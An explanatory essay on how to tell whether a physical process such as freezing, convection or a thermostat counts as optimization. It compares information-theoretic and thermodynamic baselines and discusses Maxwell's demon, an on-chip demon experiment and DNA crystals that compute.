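The excess also doesn't depend on which outcome the controller reaches. If the sensor of the single bit is always wrong, a controller designed to set the bit to 0 sets it to 1 every time. By the theorem's measure, it does as well as a controller with a perfect sensor, since both remove one bit of entropy with one bit of information.

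A measure that ranks outcomes would separate these two controllers. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to more general convex costs, including the squared distance from a target. *Proof Explained* lists a version for expected utility as an open problem. That version would determine how much information a policy must have had to achieve a certain average score on some ranking of outcomes. It would still need a blind baseline, because the frost would score well on a ranking that favors ice without using any information.

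## Choosing another baseline for comparison

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes the blind baseline as the entropy reduction that the environment can do on its own. But the blind baseline subtracts more than that, because it includes actions that are never taken and starting distributions that never occur. Other baselines avoid this by comparing the process with a goal, with thermal equilibrium, with the same actions taken without looking, or with a world without the supposed optimizer.

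Most of these comparisons use relative entropy. For two distributions p and q over the same states, the formula is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

D(p‖q) is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose the coin is certain to be under cup 1 in p, and equally likely to be under any of the eight cups in q. Then D(p‖q) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The order matters, since D(q‖p) is infinite here because seven cups have positive probability in q but zero probability in p.

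### The same actions, taken without looking

Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or mild at dusk. An hour of heating makes a cold room comfortable and a mild room too hot. Without heating, a cold room stays cold and a mild room stays comfortable. A thermostat reads the temperature and runs the heater only if the room is cold, so the room always ends up comfortable.

For another baseline, we record what the thermostat does each evening, then on later evenings play back a randomly chosen recording instead of letting the thermostat take a reading. The heater still runs on half the evenings, but often on the wrong ones. The room ends up comfortable half the time, too cold a quarter of the time and too hot a quarter of the time. The relative entropy between the outcomes with and without the reading is log₂(1/½), or 1 bit, which equals the information the reading supplied.

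*do-Divergence* proves that this relative entropy can never exceed the information used. Let O be what the controller observes and C the action it takes. Its blind copy takes each action just as often, but independently of O. Then

D(P(X′) ‖ P_blind(X′)) ≤ I(O;C).

The proof compares the two policies over the whole sequence of observation, action and final state. Observations have the same distribution under both policies, and the same rule determines the final state from the observation and action. The policies differ only in whether the action depends on the observation, so the relative entropy between the distributions of whole sequences is I(O;C). Discarding data cannot increase relative entropy, so the relative entropy between the distributions of final states is at most I(O;C).

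*do-Divergence* uses the example of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door between two halves of a box. If the demon gets every molecule into the right half, each is there with probability 1, compared with about 1/2 if it works the door in the same way without looking. The relative entropy between these two distributions is 1 bit per molecule, so sorting n molecules takes at least n bits of information.

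Rolf Landauer answered the puzzle of the demon by attributing an entropy increase to the information it must store. *do-Divergence* objects that he derived this increase by assuming the second law. The inequality above follows from probability theory alone, so it also holds for dynamics that merge states.

The proof assumes that the controller's actions don't affect its observations, which is false for a thermostat that keeps measuring the temperature of a room it has just heated. The assumption can hold if O stands for the room's starting state and the night's weather, and C for the heater's whole schedule. The blind copy then follows a schedule recorded on some other night.

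This comparison avoids two problems with the blind baseline. A blind copy never pulls a lever that the original controller didn't pull, so installing a reset lever changes nothing. The comparison also uses the actual starting distribution. In the harsher guessing game with two possible strings, the blind copy guesses right half the time, so the relative entropy between the outcomes is exactly 1 bit, which equals the controller's information. In the milder game with all 32 strings, the controller had 4 bits of information. The new inequality gives a lower bound of 1.64 bits, compared with 1.17 from Touchette and Lloyd's.

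A tray of water on a frosty night scores zero. The cold air has no alternative actions, so there is nothing to disconnect from observations, and the blind copy is the same process. A convection cell also scores zero, provided that the heating doesn't depend on the flow. A kitchen freezer has a thermostat, but the water would freeze almost as reliably if the compressor followed yesterday's schedule. If we record only whether the water freezes, the freezer's score is close to zero, which seems right because the thermostat's readings hardly affect that outcome.

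A high score doesn't require a fall in entropy, however. Suppose a five-digit binary string stays as it is if the controller's action matches it, and otherwise becomes 00000. A controller that always matches the string preserves all 5 bits of entropy, while its blind copy nearly always produces 00000. The relative entropy is about 4.7 bits, even though the controller has only preserved the string's entropy. So the comparison detects that the controller's observation affected the outcome, whether or not it narrowed the range of outcomes.

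This baseline also requires more knowledge than Touchette and Lloyd's inequality does. One has to specify which variable is the action and know what would have happened if the action had ignored the observations. If someone treated a growing crystal's surface as a controller, because its shape affects where the next molecule sticks, freezing might get a score above zero. The formula doesn't show whether that labelling is sensible.

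### Closeness to a goal

Like the excess reduction, the comparison with a blind copy does not depend on which outcome the controller reaches. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats the room only when it is mild, also scores 1 bit. An obvious remedy is to choose a goal and measure how much closer the process gets to it.

Replacing entropy with a score in Touchette and Lloyd's inequality doesn't work. Suppose a lock has a thousand possible combinations, and the score is 1 if it opens and 0 otherwise. The blind baseline allows any starting distribution, including one in which the combination is certain to be 427. A blind policy that always dials 427 then scores 1. Someone who reads the combination off a slip of paper and dials it also scores 1, so their excess over the baseline is zero.

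A sighted policy can't beat the best blind policy on any average score if the blind policy can choose its starting state. The sighted policy's average improvement is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action, so it can't exceed the improvement from the best single pair, which a blind policy can achieve by starting in that state and taking that action. This argument doesn't apply to entropy because a mixture of starting states can have more entropy than any of its components, which leaves a sighted controller more to remove.

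A theorem that does work compares the controller with its blind copy from the same start. The goal is a distribution G over final states. For each starting state x, the policy produces some distribution of final states, and the policy's loss is the average distance from the goal:

L = average over x of D(G ‖ P(X′|x)).

The theorem then says that

L(blind copy) − L(sighted) ≤ I(X;C) + correction.

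The proof is short when the controller achieves the goal exactly from every start. Its loss is then zero, and the blind copy's loss is the average distance between the two policies' final distributions. Both policies' actions pass through the same dynamics, which can't increase the distance between the policies. So the blind copy's loss is at most the average distance between the two policies' choices of action, which is I(X;C).

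The inequality needs the correction when a controller sometimes misses the goal. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone wants to carry an umbrella exactly when it rains. They follow a forecast that is right 99 per cent of the time, so their loss is log₂(1/0.99), or 0.014 bits. Their blind copy takes an umbrella on a random half of days and has a loss of 1 bit. The improvement is 0.986 bits, but the forecast supplied only 0.919 bits of information, which violates the uncorrected inequality.

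The correction is at most a constant times the square root of the controller's remaining loss, where the constant depends on the starting distribution. It therefore shrinks to zero as the controller approaches the goal. For a controller that often misses, it can be large enough to make the inequality useless.

Touchette and Lloyd's inequality is uninformative in the umbrella example because one available action is to stay at home. Someone who stays at home every day is certain not to be out and properly dressed, so the outcome has no entropy. That blind policy removes a full bit, more than the 0.92 bits removed by the person who checks the forecast. A measure that included a goal would count staying at home as a failure.

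The goal may also have high entropy. With some poker hands, the best strategy is to raise, call and fold in certain proportions, so that opponents can't exploit a pattern. A player who always raises with such a hand has a narrower range of actions and plays worse.

Another possible baseline, in place of the blind copy's loss, is the lowest loss that any blind policy could achieve. An iterative calculation finds this minimum if, for each outcome in the goal, at least one action can produce it. The calculation starts with all actions equally likely, then repeatedly shifts probability towards those that make the goal's outcomes more likely. It requires the dynamics and the starting distribution, but no record of what the controller did.

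The drawback is that actions the controller never takes affect the result again. Suppose a machine has three equally likely faults, each with its own repair, and a mechanic always diagnoses the fault correctly. A blind choice of repair works a third of the time, so the lowest blind loss is 1.58 bits, which equals the mechanic's information about the fault. If the machine also has a restart button that fixes any fault nine times out of ten, the lowest blind loss drops to 0.15 bits. The theorem then guarantees only 0.15 bits, even though the mechanic never uses the button, while the comparison with the blind copy still gives 1.58 bits.

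Freezing scores zero on this measure even if the goal is ice, because the water's blind copy freezes too. A convection cell with rolls as the goal scores zero for the same reason. If the goal is a comfortable room, the correctly wired thermostat scores 1 bit, and the one wired backwards has an infinite loss because it never makes the room comfortable. If the goal were an uncomfortable room, the faulty thermostat would score 1 bit, so the measure is useful only to the extent that the choice of goal is justified.

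### Distance from thermal equilibrium

One could also argue that freezing isn't optimization because the water is only relaxing to equilibrium. As a system in contact with a heat bath relaxes, its relative entropy to the equilibrium distribution never rises. So one might count a process as optimization only if it moves a system away from equilibrium or keeps it away.

A hypothetical molecule has two shapes, A and B, and A has the lower energy. At equilibrium, the molecule is in shape A with probability 0.9 and in shape B with probability 0.1. The table shows the results, in bits, for three starting conditions.

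| Probabilities of A and B at the start | Entropy at the start | Entropy at equilibrium | Distance from equilibrium at the start | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 0 |

From the even start, the entropy falls by 0.53 bits, and from the other two it rises. The distance from equilibrium falls every time.

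The distance from equilibrium is the total entropy that a system has yet to produce before it settles. If equilibrium favours A by nine to one, B's energy is k_BT ln 9 higher than A's. As the molecule relaxes from the even start, the probability of B drops by 0.4, and the heat released raises the bath's entropy by 0.4 × log₂ 9 ≈ 1.27 bits. The molecule's own entropy falls by 0.53 bits, so total entropy rises by 0.74 bits, which equals the distance the molecule has covered.

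*Relative Entropy in Biological Systems* (2015) states the same relation in terms of free energy, with the distance proportional to how far the system's free energy is above its steady-state value. *Time-dependent Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2009) shows that in an undriven system, the steady fall in free energy follows directly from the second law.

When water at 0 °C freezes in surroundings at −5 °C, total entropy rises by about 0.07 bits per molecule. The water therefore started roughly that far from equilibrium. This distance falls to zero as the ice forms and cools, so with equilibrium as the baseline, the water has only relaxed.

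A rule that excludes relaxation doesn't exclude convection, although nothing senses the fluid. The layer of water starts at the temperature of the upper plate, so its distance from equilibrium with that plate is zero. Once the lower plate is one degree warmer, the distance for a still layer is about 25 millionths of a bit per molecule. This is tiny, but it lasts as long as the heating does. The heating causes the distance, and the convection rolls tend to reduce it, to about 19 millionths of a bit per molecule when convection is vigorous.

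One could try to exclude convection by measuring the distance to the steady state instead of to thermal equilibrium. *About an H-theorem for systems with non-conservative interactions* (2013) gives the general result: relative entropy to the steady distribution never rises in any process, driven or not, whose chances of moving from one state to another depend only on its present state. *The Physical Origins of Entropy Production, Free Energy Dissipation* (2009) divides the entropy that a driven system produces into a part due to relaxation, which it also calls self-organization, and a part due to the energy pumped in to sustain the system. The relaxation part vanishes at the steady state, but the pumping continues. *Nonconvexity of the relative entropy for Markov dynamics* (2013) warns that the fall in relative entropy does not include the entropy that a driven steady state keeps sending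 into its surroundings.

With the steady state as the reference, the formation of convection rolls counts as relaxation too. But a room with a heater and thermostat also settles into a steady pattern, with the temperature hovering around the set point. If we treat the room, heater and thermostat as one system, its approach to that pattern is relaxation as well, so this baseline can't exclude convection without excluding thermostats.

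Thermal equilibrium is a poor baseline for judging whether a thermostat is optimizing. A thermostat that heats a house in winter keeps it away from equilibrium with the outdoors, but so does a stove that burns at full power all day. A thermostat that opens the windows when the house is hotter than the air outside moves the house towards equilibrium, so by this baseline it isn't optimizing, even though it senses the temperature and responds to it.

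### The world without the optimizer

The remaining baseline is what would have happened without the supposed optimizer. On this definition, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system didn't exist or if someone randomly rearranged its parts. The definition works well for the thermostat because, if the heater stays off without the thermostat, the room at dusk would be comfortable only half the time.

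It also includes many things that few people would call optimizers. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* objected that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and that the water would be more likely to spill if the cap were missing or scrambled. Likewise, a heated house would be more likely to get cold if its walls were missing or scrambled.

The answer for freezing depends on what we remove. Fahrenheit's supercooled water stayed liquid until he dropped in small ice crystals. It would have stayed liquid longer without the crystals, or if their molecules had been scrambled into liquid, so by this test the crystals were optimizing for ice. In convection, the heater passes the test because the rolls stop without it, but a single roll fails because a new one forms after we scramble its flow.

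These cases make the definition look too broad. Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that it is also too narrow. He adapted a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility. In one example, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him if she had decided not to. The chip never activates. Alice seems responsible for the killing, although she couldn't have avoided it.

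In Filan's version, he is playing the board game Go well by imagining the consequences of possible moves. The Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, unnoticed, and will take over if Filan starts playing badly or vanishes. Shin would play even better, so removing Filan or scrambling his parts would make his side more likely to win. By the definition, then, Filan is not optimizing for a win, even though he is plainly trying to win and is good at it.

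Engineers often build backups like the one in this example. Suppose an incubator has two thermostats, and the second takes over if the first fails. Removing the first makes no difference to the temperature, so by this definition the first thermostat isn't optimizing, even while it alone is controlling the temperature.

One reply to Filan accepts the verdict about the game. If he cared only about his side winning, then anything short of letting Shin play was a failure to optimize for that goal. But he may have been optimizing very well for a different goal, such as winning by himself or having fun. Because any behaviour could be said to perfectly achieve the goal of behaving in exactly that way, the reply proposes counting only goals that are simple to state in some fixed language.

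The reply also admits that this leaves out mistakes, and Filan doesn't know that Shin is there. The reply's example is a woman who has spent her life in a room with a button. She loves paintings, and people outside have given her overwhelming evidence that the button creates them, but it actually destroys them. Judged by results, she is optimizing for the destruction of paintings. To avoid that conclusion, we have to average over the situations she might have been in, given her evidence, which requires probabilities. Using the same probabilities for everyone will make people with different expectations look foolish, while using hers requires some way to extract them from her.

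I think the reply saves the definition only by changing it a good deal, because the comparison now depends on what the player believes as well as on what would happen without him. A thermostat has no obvious beliefs about whether a spare is installed, so this approach is hard to apply to it.

Backups are also a problem for the blind copy. If someone disconnects the first thermostat's actions from its readings, the incubator drifts, the spare takes over, and the temperature ends up much the same, so the relative entropy is close to zero. The result in *do-Divergence* still holds, because it only sets a lower bound on the information, but the score no longer shows that the first thermostat was sensing anything. The score can even be positive when a player's own moves made winning less likely. In the Go game, if Filan wins 70 per cent of his games and would win 95 per cent with Shin's help,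 the relative entropy is 0.47 bits.

Filan thinks another definition handles his example better. *The ground of optimization* defines optimization by whether the whole physical system, including both the optimizer and the thing it acts on, tends to move from a broad range of starting states to a small set of target states despite disturbances. Applying this definition doesn't require removing anything, so a backup causes no problem. But because the definition applies to the system as a whole, it doesn't identify which part is doing the optimizing.

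### Does physics choose the baseline?

The same few processes get very different verdicts.

| Compared with | Water freezing outdoors | Convection | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same actions without looking | Zero | Zero | 1 bit in the room at dusk |
| The same, scored by closeness to a goal | Zero | Zero | 1 bit if the goal is a comfortable room |
| Thermal equilibrium | Moves closer | Heating moves the fluid away | Moves the house away or closer, depending on the weather |
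| The world without some part | A seed crystal passes the test | The heater passes, but a single roll fails | Passes unless it has a backup |

Thermal equilibrium is arguably the most physical baseline, since it requires no goal and no decision about what counts as an action. Given a heat bath, physics determines the equilibrium distribution, and the second law determines the direction of change.

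However, it leaves open which surroundings count as the bath. Suppose water at 20 °C goes into a kitchen freezer and becomes ice at −18 °C. The water has relaxed relative to the air in the freezer, but relative to a kitchen at 20 °C it began at equilibrium and ended about 0.3 bits per molecule away, which is possible because the compressor did work. Both comparisons are correct, and someone interested in what the whole appliance achieves will want the second.

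Relative entropy is also not the only measure of distance that always falls. *Family of additive entropy functions out of thermodynamic limit* points out that every convex function of one variable gives another such measure. Requiring the distances of independent systems to add up, which is reasonable when counting bits, narrows the choice sharply. But even a unique measure of distance from equilibrium would not explain why optimization should mean moving away from equilibrium, and the thermostat that opens the windows is a good reason to doubt that it does.

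Physics determines the result of each comparison once someone has specified the system, the alternative and the outcomes that matter, but it doesn't determine those choices. An engineer deciding whether a sensor is worth its price should compare the controller with its blind copy. Someone deciding whether to pay for a thermostat at all should compare the house with and without one, and a spare thermostat already on the wall is a reason not to buy another. The removal baseline is the wrong choice in Filan's example because it likewise measures what difference the player makes, when we wanted to know what the player is doing.

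In a later review of his bottle-cap essay, Filan wrote that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. If he is right, we have to examine a system's mechanism to settle whether it is an optimizer, because comparing outcomes is not enough.

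## Finding out whether anything in the process is sensing

If agency is a fact about mechanism, as Filan holds, one has to look inside the water and its surroundings for something that senses. But one must first decide which part is the system and which part might be the sensor, and the answer could depend on that choice. Physicists studying Maxwell's demon have met the same problem, and some have built devices in which they can measure the temperatures of the sensor and the system separately.

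### Three ways to lower a system's entropy

In a post on algorithmic thermodynamics, which measures entropy by the lengths of computer programs, Daniel C divides the world into an agent, the system it acts on, and the rest of the environment. Because the laws of mechanics never merge states of the whole, the agent can lower the system's entropy in only three ways:

1. It releases heat into the environment, whose entropy rises.
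2. It measures the system and stores the result in its own memory, whose entropy rises.
3. It already has mutual information with the system and uses it to clear the system's copy. Nothing else then has to gain entropy.

Freezing looks like the first of these, but without the agent. The difference between the other two is easiest to see with a pair of bits, one for the system and one for a memory. In the table, x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each pair gives the system's bit first.

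| Operation | Before | After | Mutual information before | Entropy the system loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the system's bit into a blank memory | (x, 0) | (x, x) | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the system's bit if the memory holds 1 | (x, x) | (0, x) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Swap the two bits | (x, 0) | (0, x) | 0 | 1 bit |

Copying and then flipping has the same overall effect as the swap, so an observer who sees only the beginning and the end can't tell whether the memory measured the system and acted on the result or the two bits changed places. In the first case, both bits hold x after the copying step, and the memory's bit then determines what happens to the system. A swap doesn't need such a step. For example, if the bits are black and white marbles in two trays, someone can exchange the marbles without looking at them.

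### The record that freezing leaves behind

Suppose a tiny system has eight liquid arrangements and one ice arrangement. Its surroundings have one possible state while cold and sixteen after absorbing the heat of freezing. The eight liquid arrangements are equally likely at the start, and after some time the system is certain to be ice.

Reversible dynamics keep the eight starting arrangements of the liquid distinct. All eight end in the same ice arrangement, so the surroundings must end in a different state for each. The exact final state of the surroundings therefore identifies the starting arrangement, so they now hold 3 bits of information about the system's past.

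A thermometer would show only that the surroundings had warmed up. Someone relying on it would consider all sixteen warm states possible and put the surroundings' entropy at 4 bits. The system has lost 3 bits, so by that count total entropy has risen by 1 bit. The exact total is still 3 bits, because only eight of the sixteen warm states can occur.

For a real tray of water, the record is spread over the ice and the air together, in the positions and velocities of their molecules. There are too many molecules for anyone to read it, but it exists. If someone could reverse the velocity of every molecule, the ice would melt and the water would return to its original arrangement, even with the air below 0 °C.

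The record forms only as the liquid freezes. The cold surroundings started in the same state whatever the liquid's arrangement, so they could not have responded differently to different arrangements. In the reversed process, the surroundings would have to hold information beforehand, because they would have to start in one of the eight warm states, out of sixteen, that lead back to liquid on schedule. Any ordinary cold air will freeze the tray, but air would be arranged precisely enough to reverse the process only by an extraordinary coincidence.

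### Maxwell's demon

In James Clerk Maxwell's original thought experiment of 1867, the demon lets fast molecules through a door in one direction and slow ones in the other. Heat then passes from the colder gas to the hotter one, which seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics.

Daniel C uses the simpler version, in which the demon gathers all the molecules on the right. The gas then no longer shows which side each molecule started on, so the demon's memory must store that information.

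The demon can sometimes shorten its record. If a thousand molecules happened to start alternately on the left and the right, a brief instruction could replace a list of a thousand entries. Daniel C therefore prefers to measure the entropy of a state by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Mutual information can then be defined for one particular memory and one particular gas, without any probability distribution. In principle, one could ask whether the air over a single tray on a single night had information about the water, but this is little help in practice because no general procedure can find the shortest program.

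A demon and a thermostat both sense, but they measure different things. According to *Illusory cracks in the second law of thermodynamics in quantum nanoelectronics* (2023), a demon has to capture information about individual particles. A thermostat reads a temperature, which is an average over many particles. Only the demon can make a gas lose entropy without an equal or larger entropy gain in the heat baths.

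### What information is worth in heat and work

Leo Szilard reduced the demon's task to a box containing a single molecule. The demon slides a partition into the middle, finds out which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule push the partition towards the empty side. As the one-molecule gas expands, it draws heat from its surroundings and does k_BT ln 2 of work, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

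Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, proved that no feedback scheme of this kind can do better. For a system in contact with one heat bath,

work extracted ≤ fall in free energy + (k_BT ln 2) × I,

where I is the number of bits that the measurement supplied. Their proof first shows that feedback can't lower the entropy of the system and its baths together by more than I. This is Touchette and Lloyd's inequality with a blind baseline of zero, which is the right baseline because the system and baths together evolve reversibly.

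*Quantum and Information Thermodynamics* (2016) reports that experiments have confirmed the bound, but that researchers seldom state the conditions it places on the measurement. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) lists several assumptions behind Sagawa and Ueda's analysis, including a perfectly reversible feedback step, and derives inequalities that hold without them.

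The demon can't keep extracting work indefinitely without using any, because its memory fills up and has to be cleared. By Landauer's bound, resetting a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, when no copy of it exists elsewhere, releases at least k_BT ln 2 of heat. That minimum exactly cancels the gain from Szilard's engine.

Freezing obeys the same bound. When water at 0 °C freezes in surroundings at −5 °C, it loses 22.0 joules per kelvin of entropy per mole, so it must release at least 22.0 × 268.15 ≈ 5900 joules of heat per mole. It releases 6010, about 2 per cent more. In this respect, freezing erases the liquid's arrangement much as a computer erases a memory. The right amount of heat is therefore a sign that the system's possible earlier states have become indistinguishable, but it gives no reason to think that anything sensed them.

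To separate the two, one needs an account that includes correlations. Sagawa and Ueda (2012), in *Fluctuation Theorem with Information Exchange*, considered a system that interacts with a second part, which itself stays unchanged during the process. They proved that, on average,

entropy change of the system + entropy change of its heat baths ≥ I(after) − I(before),

where I is the mutual information between the system and the second part. A measurement creates mutual information, so it makes the right side positive and adds to the entropy that the process must produce. Feedback uses mutual information up, which makes the right side negative and allows the system to lose entropy without releasing heat.

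When the memory already holds a copy, clearing the system's bit changes the left side by −1 bit and uses 1 bit of mutual information, so the two sides are equal. For water that freezes in surroundings at −5 °C, the left side is the net gain of 0.07 bits per molecule calculated earlier. The heat released adds more entropy to the surroundings than the water loses, so no information is needed to account for the loss.

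A negative left side would be evidence of a demon, unless something outside the account, such as a blank memory, absorbed the missing entropy. The swap, for example, lowers the system's entropy by 1 bit without heat, although the memory had no information beforehand. The inequality doesn't cover the swap because the memory changes during the process. An investigator therefore has to rule out such absorption before inferring that something sensed the system.

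### Information flow and where to draw the boundary

In Szilard's engine, measurement comes first and feedback second. Many devices don't have these separate stages. *Role of measurement-feedback separation in autonomous Maxwell's demons* (2015) explains that in a demon that runs by itself, measurement and feedback can both happen at random times, so one generally can't separate them.

Horowitz and Esposito (2014), in *Thermodynamics with continuous information flow*, found a way to keep accounts for such devices. They consider two coupled parts, X and Y, which influence each other but never change at the same instant. Every change in their mutual information then comes either from a change in X or from a change in Y. The information flow of X is the rate at which its own changes raise the mutual information. If the flow is positive, X is learning about Y. If it is negative, X is using the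 information up or destroying it. Each part obeys its own version of the second law:

entropy change of X + entropy change of X's surroundings ≥ information gained through X's changes.

When the device runs steadily, the mutual information stays constant, so one part gains information exactly as fast as the other uses it.

Suppose a memory bit follows a system bit and matches it 90 per cent of the time, with 0 and 1 equally common. Their mutual information is 0.53 bits. When thermal motion flips the system's bit and the memory then flips to match it again, the memory's change contributes log₂(0.9/0.1) ≈ 3.2 bits to the information flow and the system's change −3.2 bits. If this happens a thousand times a second, the memory gains about 3200 bits per second.

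Two small magnets that tend to line up can also match 90 per cent of the time. But in thermal equilibrium, every sequence of changes happens as often as its reverse, so each magnet breaks the match as often as it restores it. The information flow between them is therefore zero. The correlations between neighbouring molecules in a finished ice crystal are of this kind, so they are not evidence that the molecules sense one another.

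The boundary matters because adding the inequalities for X and Y cancels the information terms. Horowitz and Esposito point out that an information engine becomes an ordinary thermodynamic engine when one boundary encloses both engine and memory. Their example is a model of two quantum dots, tiny traps that each hold at most one electron. One dot follows the other and drives a current against a voltage. Taken as a whole, the device is a thermoelectric generator, powered by heat flowing from hot leads to a cold one.

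Sensing can take place within a system even if the account of the whole has no information term. Similarly, the rent a tenant pays a landlord disappears if an accountant treats the two as one household, although the money still changes hands. Whether one dot follows the other is a physical fact once the dots have been specified. To show that nothing senses the freezing water, one therefore has to consider the parts inside the system that could act as sensors, even if heat explains everything when the tray and the air are treated as a whole.

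A positive information flow does not prove that something is sensing either. *Information Arbitrage in Bipartite Heat Engines* (2023) shows that any heat engine made of two such coupled parts must use information to deliver power, yet many of these engines contain nothing an engineer would call a sensor. One could conclude that sensing is more common in physics than people suppose, or that it requires more than information flow. Horowitz and Esposito also warn of the opposite mistake, since some demons don't fit the two-part description and can turn the low entropy of a blank memory into work without relying on mutual information. The swap is a simple example because it changes both bits at once.

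### An electronic demon with its own thermometer

In *On-chip Maxwell's demon as an information-powered refrigerator*, Koski, Kutvonen and colleagues (2015) built a demon that runs by itself. The demon acted on a single-electron transistor, a tiny metal island between two leads, with junctions that electrons cross one at a time. Electrical repulsion limited the island to at most one extra electron. The demon was a second island with its own lead, close enough to the first that each responded to the other's charge.

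When an electron entered the transistor's island, an electron left the demon's island. The demon's island then had a positive charge, which made it harder for the first electron to leave. Once that electron escaped, another moved onto the demon's island and made it negative, which repelled the next electron entering the transistor's island. Electrons therefore had to climb an energy barrier both to enter the transistor's island and to leave it. They took the energy from thermal motion, so the transistor cooled.

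The demon had to react before the next electron moved, so the researchers gave its junctions a resistance of 43 kilohms, compared with 580 kilohms for the transistor's. Electrons could therefore cross the demon's junctions much more readily. The state of the demon's island thus depended on the state of the transistor's island, and in turn changed what the next electron could do. No outside computer or experimenter took part in this loop.

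The chip sat in a refrigerator at 0.04 kelvin. At the best setting, a voltage of 20 microvolts across the transistor, about four million electrons crossed it each second. Both of the transistor's leads cooled, with an estimated cooling power of 6 attowatts (6 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts), while the demon warmed up and gave off about 19 attowatts. If the demon had responded correctly to every electron, it would have given off about 36 attowatts, so the researchers estimated that it controlled about 52 per cent of them. When they locked the demon's island in one state, its temperature no longer changed. One of the transistor's leads could still cool, but the transistor as a whole warmed up.

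Koski and colleagues put the demon's information flow at about 36 million bits per second (25 million nats). The transistor was at roughly 0.06 to 0.08 kelvin, so a cooling power of 6 attowatts lowered its entropy by 8 to 10 million bits per second. The demon gathered about four times the minimum information needed for that reduction. Its heat raised entropy elsewhere by about 36 million bits per second, so total entropy still rose, as the second law requires.

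The researchers inferred the information flow from the demon's heat instead of recording the states of the two islands. They used a model in which the two quantities differ by less than 15 per cent at low voltages. The cooling is more direct evidence, since they measured temperatures on both sides.

A boundary drawn around both islands hides what passes between them, and from outside the device just turns about 12 attowatts of electrical power into heat, as any resistor would. Both energy and information pass between the islands. By Horowitz and Esposito's comparison, energy affects the transistor nearly as strongly as information does, so the device falls short of an ideal demon, which would work by information alone.

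An apparent demon can also mislead investigators by only seeming to reverse a current, as Freitas and Esposito (2020) describe in *Characterizing autonomous Maxwell demons*. Suppose 5 units of heat per second flow through a system from a hot reservoir to a cold one, while a separate device moves 8 units per second from the cold reservoir to the hot one. At the reservoirs, heat appears to flow from cold to hot at 3 units per second, although the flow through the system still runs from hot to cold. Freitas and Esposito show that random fluctuations in the currents distinguish this case from a real reversal.

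A demon can act on more than single electrons. *Information flows in macroscopic Maxwell's demons* (2022) models a circuit of two inverters, standard components of computer chips, in which one monitors the other's output. With enough voltage on the monitoring inverter, the current through the other one reverses. The model includes measurement noise and feedback delay, but it is a calculation, not an experiment.

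### Crystals that compute

Some crystals, built from small pieces of DNA called tiles, process information as they grow, which makes it harder to say why the growth of ice should count as a process without sensing. Foresight Institute's *Self computing growing DNA crystals developed* describes tiles from Erik Winfree's group at the California Institute of Technology. Each consists of four knotted strands of DNA with loose "sticky ends". A sticky end binds strongly only to a matching one, so researchers can program which tiles fit together.

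At a suitable temperature, a tile tends to stay on the crystal if it forms two bonds and soon falls off if it forms only one. Suppose two neighbouring tiles at the crystal's edge display a 0 and a 1. Only a tile that matches both will stay, and its designers can choose the symbol it displays to the next row. If each new tile displays 1 when the two tiles it bonds to differ and 0 when they agree, the crystal grows a Sierpinski triangle, a pattern of triangles within triangles. Doty (2021) gave a talk on such systems titled *Crystals that think about how they're growing*.

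Water molecules also tend to stay where they form more bonds, but the edge of a perfect ice crystal always offers essentially the same kind of site. The edge of a computing crystal can have many different patterns, and the pattern determines which tile attaches. This edge meets the first part of the definition of a controller because its state selects what happens next.

The crystal can compute without sensing. The first row and the set of tiles determine the pattern on the edge. If the experimenter chose the first row without regard to the free tiles in the solution, the edge contains no information about where those tiles are. Even if the crystal runs a long program on that input, it follows a blind policy, like a washing machine running a fixed cycle.

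*The Self-Replication and Evolution of DNA Crystals* (Schulman, 2007) describes a design for DNA ribbons in which each new row copies the sequence of the row before. If a ribbon breaks, both pieces can go on copying the sequence. Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that life began with clay crystals that reproduced in this way. Schulman's experiments showed only that ribbons kept a preference for a certain width into a second generation. In R&D World's *Researchers demonstrate primitive mechanism of chemical into self replication*, Winfree says that a later experiment did not fully demonstrate Cairns-Smith's theory either.

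A growing ice crystal also copies information, because each molecule that joins it adopts the orientation of the first nucleus. At a resolution of one degree, an ice crystal has about 1.2 million distinguishable orientations, so the nucleus fixes about 20 bits, which the crystal repeats through perhaps 10²³ molecules. The nucleus contains no information about where those molecules were beforehand.

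In *How crystals that sense and respond to their environments could evolve*, Schulman and Winfree describe hypothetical crystals that grow where some building materials are scarce. Under certain conditions, a crystal that computes as it grows can predict which materials are abundant, and the crystals with the most accurate programs grow fastest.

Suppose two kinds of tile, A and B, are each abundant half the time. A crystal that can use only A stalls whenever A runs out. A crystal whose edge always matches the abundant kind never stalls, and its edge has 1 bit of information about the solution. The edge might get this bit from tiles that attached recently. Or the crystal might run a program that happens to suit its surroundings, while crystals with unsuitable programs died out. In the second case, selection among many crystals has created the dependence between edge and solution, and no single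 crystal has measured anything. Either kind of crystal would be quite unlike ice, but Schulman and Winfree's crystals exist only in a model of growth.

### Nucleation that recognizes pictures

Evans, O'Brien and colleagues showed in the laboratory that the first step of crystal growth can sort complicated inputs (*Pattern recognition in the nucleation kinetics of non-equilibrium self-assembly*, 2022). They designed 917 kinds of DNA tile that can assemble into any of three flat shapes, which they called H, A and M. Of these tiles, 168 appear in all three shapes, 203 in two and 546 in only one. When every tile was equally common, the mixture produced roughly equal amounts of the three shapes.

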